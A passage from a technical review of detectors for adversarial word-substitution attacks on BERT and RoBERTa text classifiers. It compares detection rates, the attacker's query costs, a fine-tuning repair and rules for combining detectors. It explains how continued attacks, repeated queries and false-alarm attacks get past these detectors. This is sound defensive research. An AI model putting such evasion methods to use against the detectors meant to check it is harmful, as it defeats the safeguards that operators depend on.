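|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.2 / 41.9 | 76.1 / 83.3 | 45.7 / 49.9 |
| FGWS | 62.9 / 61.8 | 83.0 / 84.8 | 67.1 / 72.2 |
| Confidence | 64.0 / 31.2 | 95.2 / 82.0 | 73.9 / 66.0 |
| RDE | 62.9 / 31.9 | 96.0 / 71.9 | 72.0 / 31.5 |

RDE's AUC fell by 5.0 points on SST-2, from 86.5% to 81.5%, but its detection rate halved. On AG News, its AUC fell by 4.5 points and its detection rate by 24 points. An operator using a fixed threshold would therefore lose much more protection than one would expect from the drop in AUC.

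The Yelp figures need more caution. RDE caught only 72% of ordinary TextFooler attacks there, compared with 98% in the original benchmark, so the two teams' versions of the test differ in some way. On AG News, their results for ordinary attacks agree closely.

The confidence threshold still catches 82% of the continued attacks on AG News, although the classifier is at least 90% confident in every one. The threshold must therefore be above 90%, which is possible because the classifier is even more confident on most clean news items. An attacker could evade the threshold by continuing until the classifier's confidence exceeds it.

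The pattern has exceptions. Against BAE on Yelp, RDE did about as well on continued attacks as on ordinary ones (66% and 65%). On SST-2, FGWS's detection rate against BAE fell from 38% on ordinary attacks to 20% on continued ones. BAE's fluent replacements apparently don't always make continued attacks easier for FGWS to detect.

On SST-2, RDE still detects continued attacks much better than random guessing would at the same false positive rate. Its F1 is 45.0%, while a detector that flagged 10% of all texts at random would have an F1 of only 16.7% on a balanced test set. Yin and colleagues describe existing detectors as worse than random guessing on these attacks because some F1 scores fall below 50%, but random guessing would not reach 50% at this false positive rate.

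### A partial repair with 80 old attacks

Yoo and colleagues recovered some of RDE's losses by briefly fine-tuning the victim classifier. They used 80 adversarial texts from the ordinary attack, in five steps of 16. Each step makes the classifier less certain about these texts by increasing the entropy of its output:

entropy = −(sum over classes of p × log p).

With two classes, entropy is 0.20 when the classifier gives them 95% and 5%, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50% each. The aim is to move adversarial texts back towards the decision boundary, where RDE can detect them. These are the AUCs for the continued attacks:

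| Attack and classifier | RDE | RDE after fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 94.7% | 95.6% | 30% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 92.9% | 94.5% | 28% |
| PWWS, BERT | 92.4% | 94.2% | 64% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 92.0% | 94.5% | 48% |

The repair barely affects ordinary accuracy, which went from 95.1% to 95.2% for RoBERTa, and it works without any examples of the continued attack. But the defender now needs some adversarial texts and permission to change the classifier, neither of which RDE originally required. Yoo and colleagues do not report results against an attacker who adapts to the fine-tuned classifier.

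### The cost to the attacker

Continuing the attack takes more work. For TextFooler on RoBERTa, the average number of queries per text rose from 625 to 786, or 26%.

Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE. To approximate this case, they continued the attack until the classifier was more than 99% confident in the wrong label. The resulting texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, and were less similar to the originals. A reader, or a detector that examines the wording, might therefore catch them.

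At 90% confidence, quality may drop only slightly. Yin and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the altered texts kept the original meaning. The average fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp, and grammatical errors hardly increased. These ratings are consistent with the results at 99%, but they suggest that an attacker can halve RDE's detection rate on short reviews without making the texts noticeably worse.

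Some texts that escape detection are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attack has changed their true label. Such texts can lie deep in the other class. Yin and colleagues had people relabel texts produced by ordinary BAE attacks on SST-2. The raters judged that the true sentiment had changed in 60% of the texts that the team's detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one missed text, BAE had changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen".

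### Scores without a gradient

Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE's halfspace-mass depth provides a security guarantee because it is not differentiable. The score changes only when a text crosses one of the random cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker therefore can't use the gradient to find which direction improves the score fastest.

If the detector's score has no gradient, attackers lose one tool, but attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS need only the classifier's responses. The attacks in Colombo and colleagues' benchmark average about 800 queries per text. An attacker who can also see the detector's response can use repeated queries to find which changes help, without needing a gradient.

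An attacker may not need to see the detector's output to evade it. The continued attacks lowered RDE's AUC even though the attacker used only the classifier's confidence. LAROUSSE uses the same kind of feature vector, so moving a text towards the centre of the wrong class should raise its depth too. The benchmark doesn't test this prediction, because all nine of its attacks ignore the detector.

Repeated attempts give an attacker a better chance of evading any detector. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts on the same text are probably not independent. Limiting queries and hiding the detector's scores would make it harder to find an attack that gets through, and these measures work equally well for detectors with and without gradients.

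### Combining detectors

Combining detectors that measure different signals seems worthwhile, since the continued attacks were harder to detect with RDE but easier with perplexity and usually with FGWS. To evade them all, an attacker would have to find common, fluent replacements that also move the feature vector into the wrong class, which leaves fewer candidates.

The rule for combining them affects the false positive rate. Take the results for continued TextFooler attacks on AG News, where RDE caught 71.9% and FGWS 84.8%, each at a 10% FPR. If their errors were independent, the simple rules would give:

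| Rule | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | 96% | 19% |
| Flag only if both do | 61% | 1% |

To keep the overall FPR at 10% with the "either" rule, the operator would have to set each detector's FPR to about 5%, so the TPR would be below 96%. An attacker may also want to trigger the detector. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, found that attackers can make detectors, including FGWS, raise false alarms on text that the classifier labels correctly.

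Colombo and colleagues did not measure the combination of scores they suggested. Yin and colleagues measured one, although both of the signals in their detector, ADDMU, come from the victim classifier's output. For the first signal, ADDMU runs the same text ten times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the class probabilities vary. For the second, it makes 100 copies of the text with 10% to 40% of the tokens masked and computes

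average over the copies of (1 − confidence in the original label).

ADDMU then converts each signal to a p-value, the share of clean texts with a value at least as high, and combines the two with Fisher's method. If q is the product of the two p-values and the signals are independent on clean texts, the combined p-value is

q(1 − ln q).

Suppose a text has a p-value of 0.1 on each signal, meaning that one clean text in ten is at least as suspicious. The product of the p-values, q, is then 0.01, and the combined p-value is 0.056. Two moderately suspicious signals are stronger evidence together than either is alone. The signals are probably correlated in practice, so an operator should set the threshold using clean texts.

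The combination of the masking and network signals did best in 70 of 96 comparisons with each signal alone, but the gain over the better signal can be small. On AG News, the masking signal alone detected 98.9% of ordinary TextFooler attacks and the combination detected 99.2%. On SNLI, which uses pairs of sentences, the network signal alone detected 65.1% and the combination detected 68.9%.

ADDMU still performs well when attacks continue. It detected 62% of continued TextFooler attacks on SST-2, 98% on AG News and 73% on Yelp, but was clearly better than FGWS only on AG News. Its lead over FGWS was larger against continued BAE attacks. On SST-2, for example, ADDMU detected 51% of them and FGWS detected 20%.

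Yin and colleagues also tried averaging RDE's score over masked copies of the text. This raised its detection rate against ordinary TextFooler attacks from 96.0% to 97.4% on AG News but lowered it from 46.3% to 41.0% on SNLI. They report that averaging usually helps, especially against continued attacks.

ADDMU runs the classifier about 110 extra times per text, and Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on attacked validation texts. Their continued attacks raise the classifier's confidence but do not target either of ADDMU's signals, so ADDMU's detection rates are also upper estimates.
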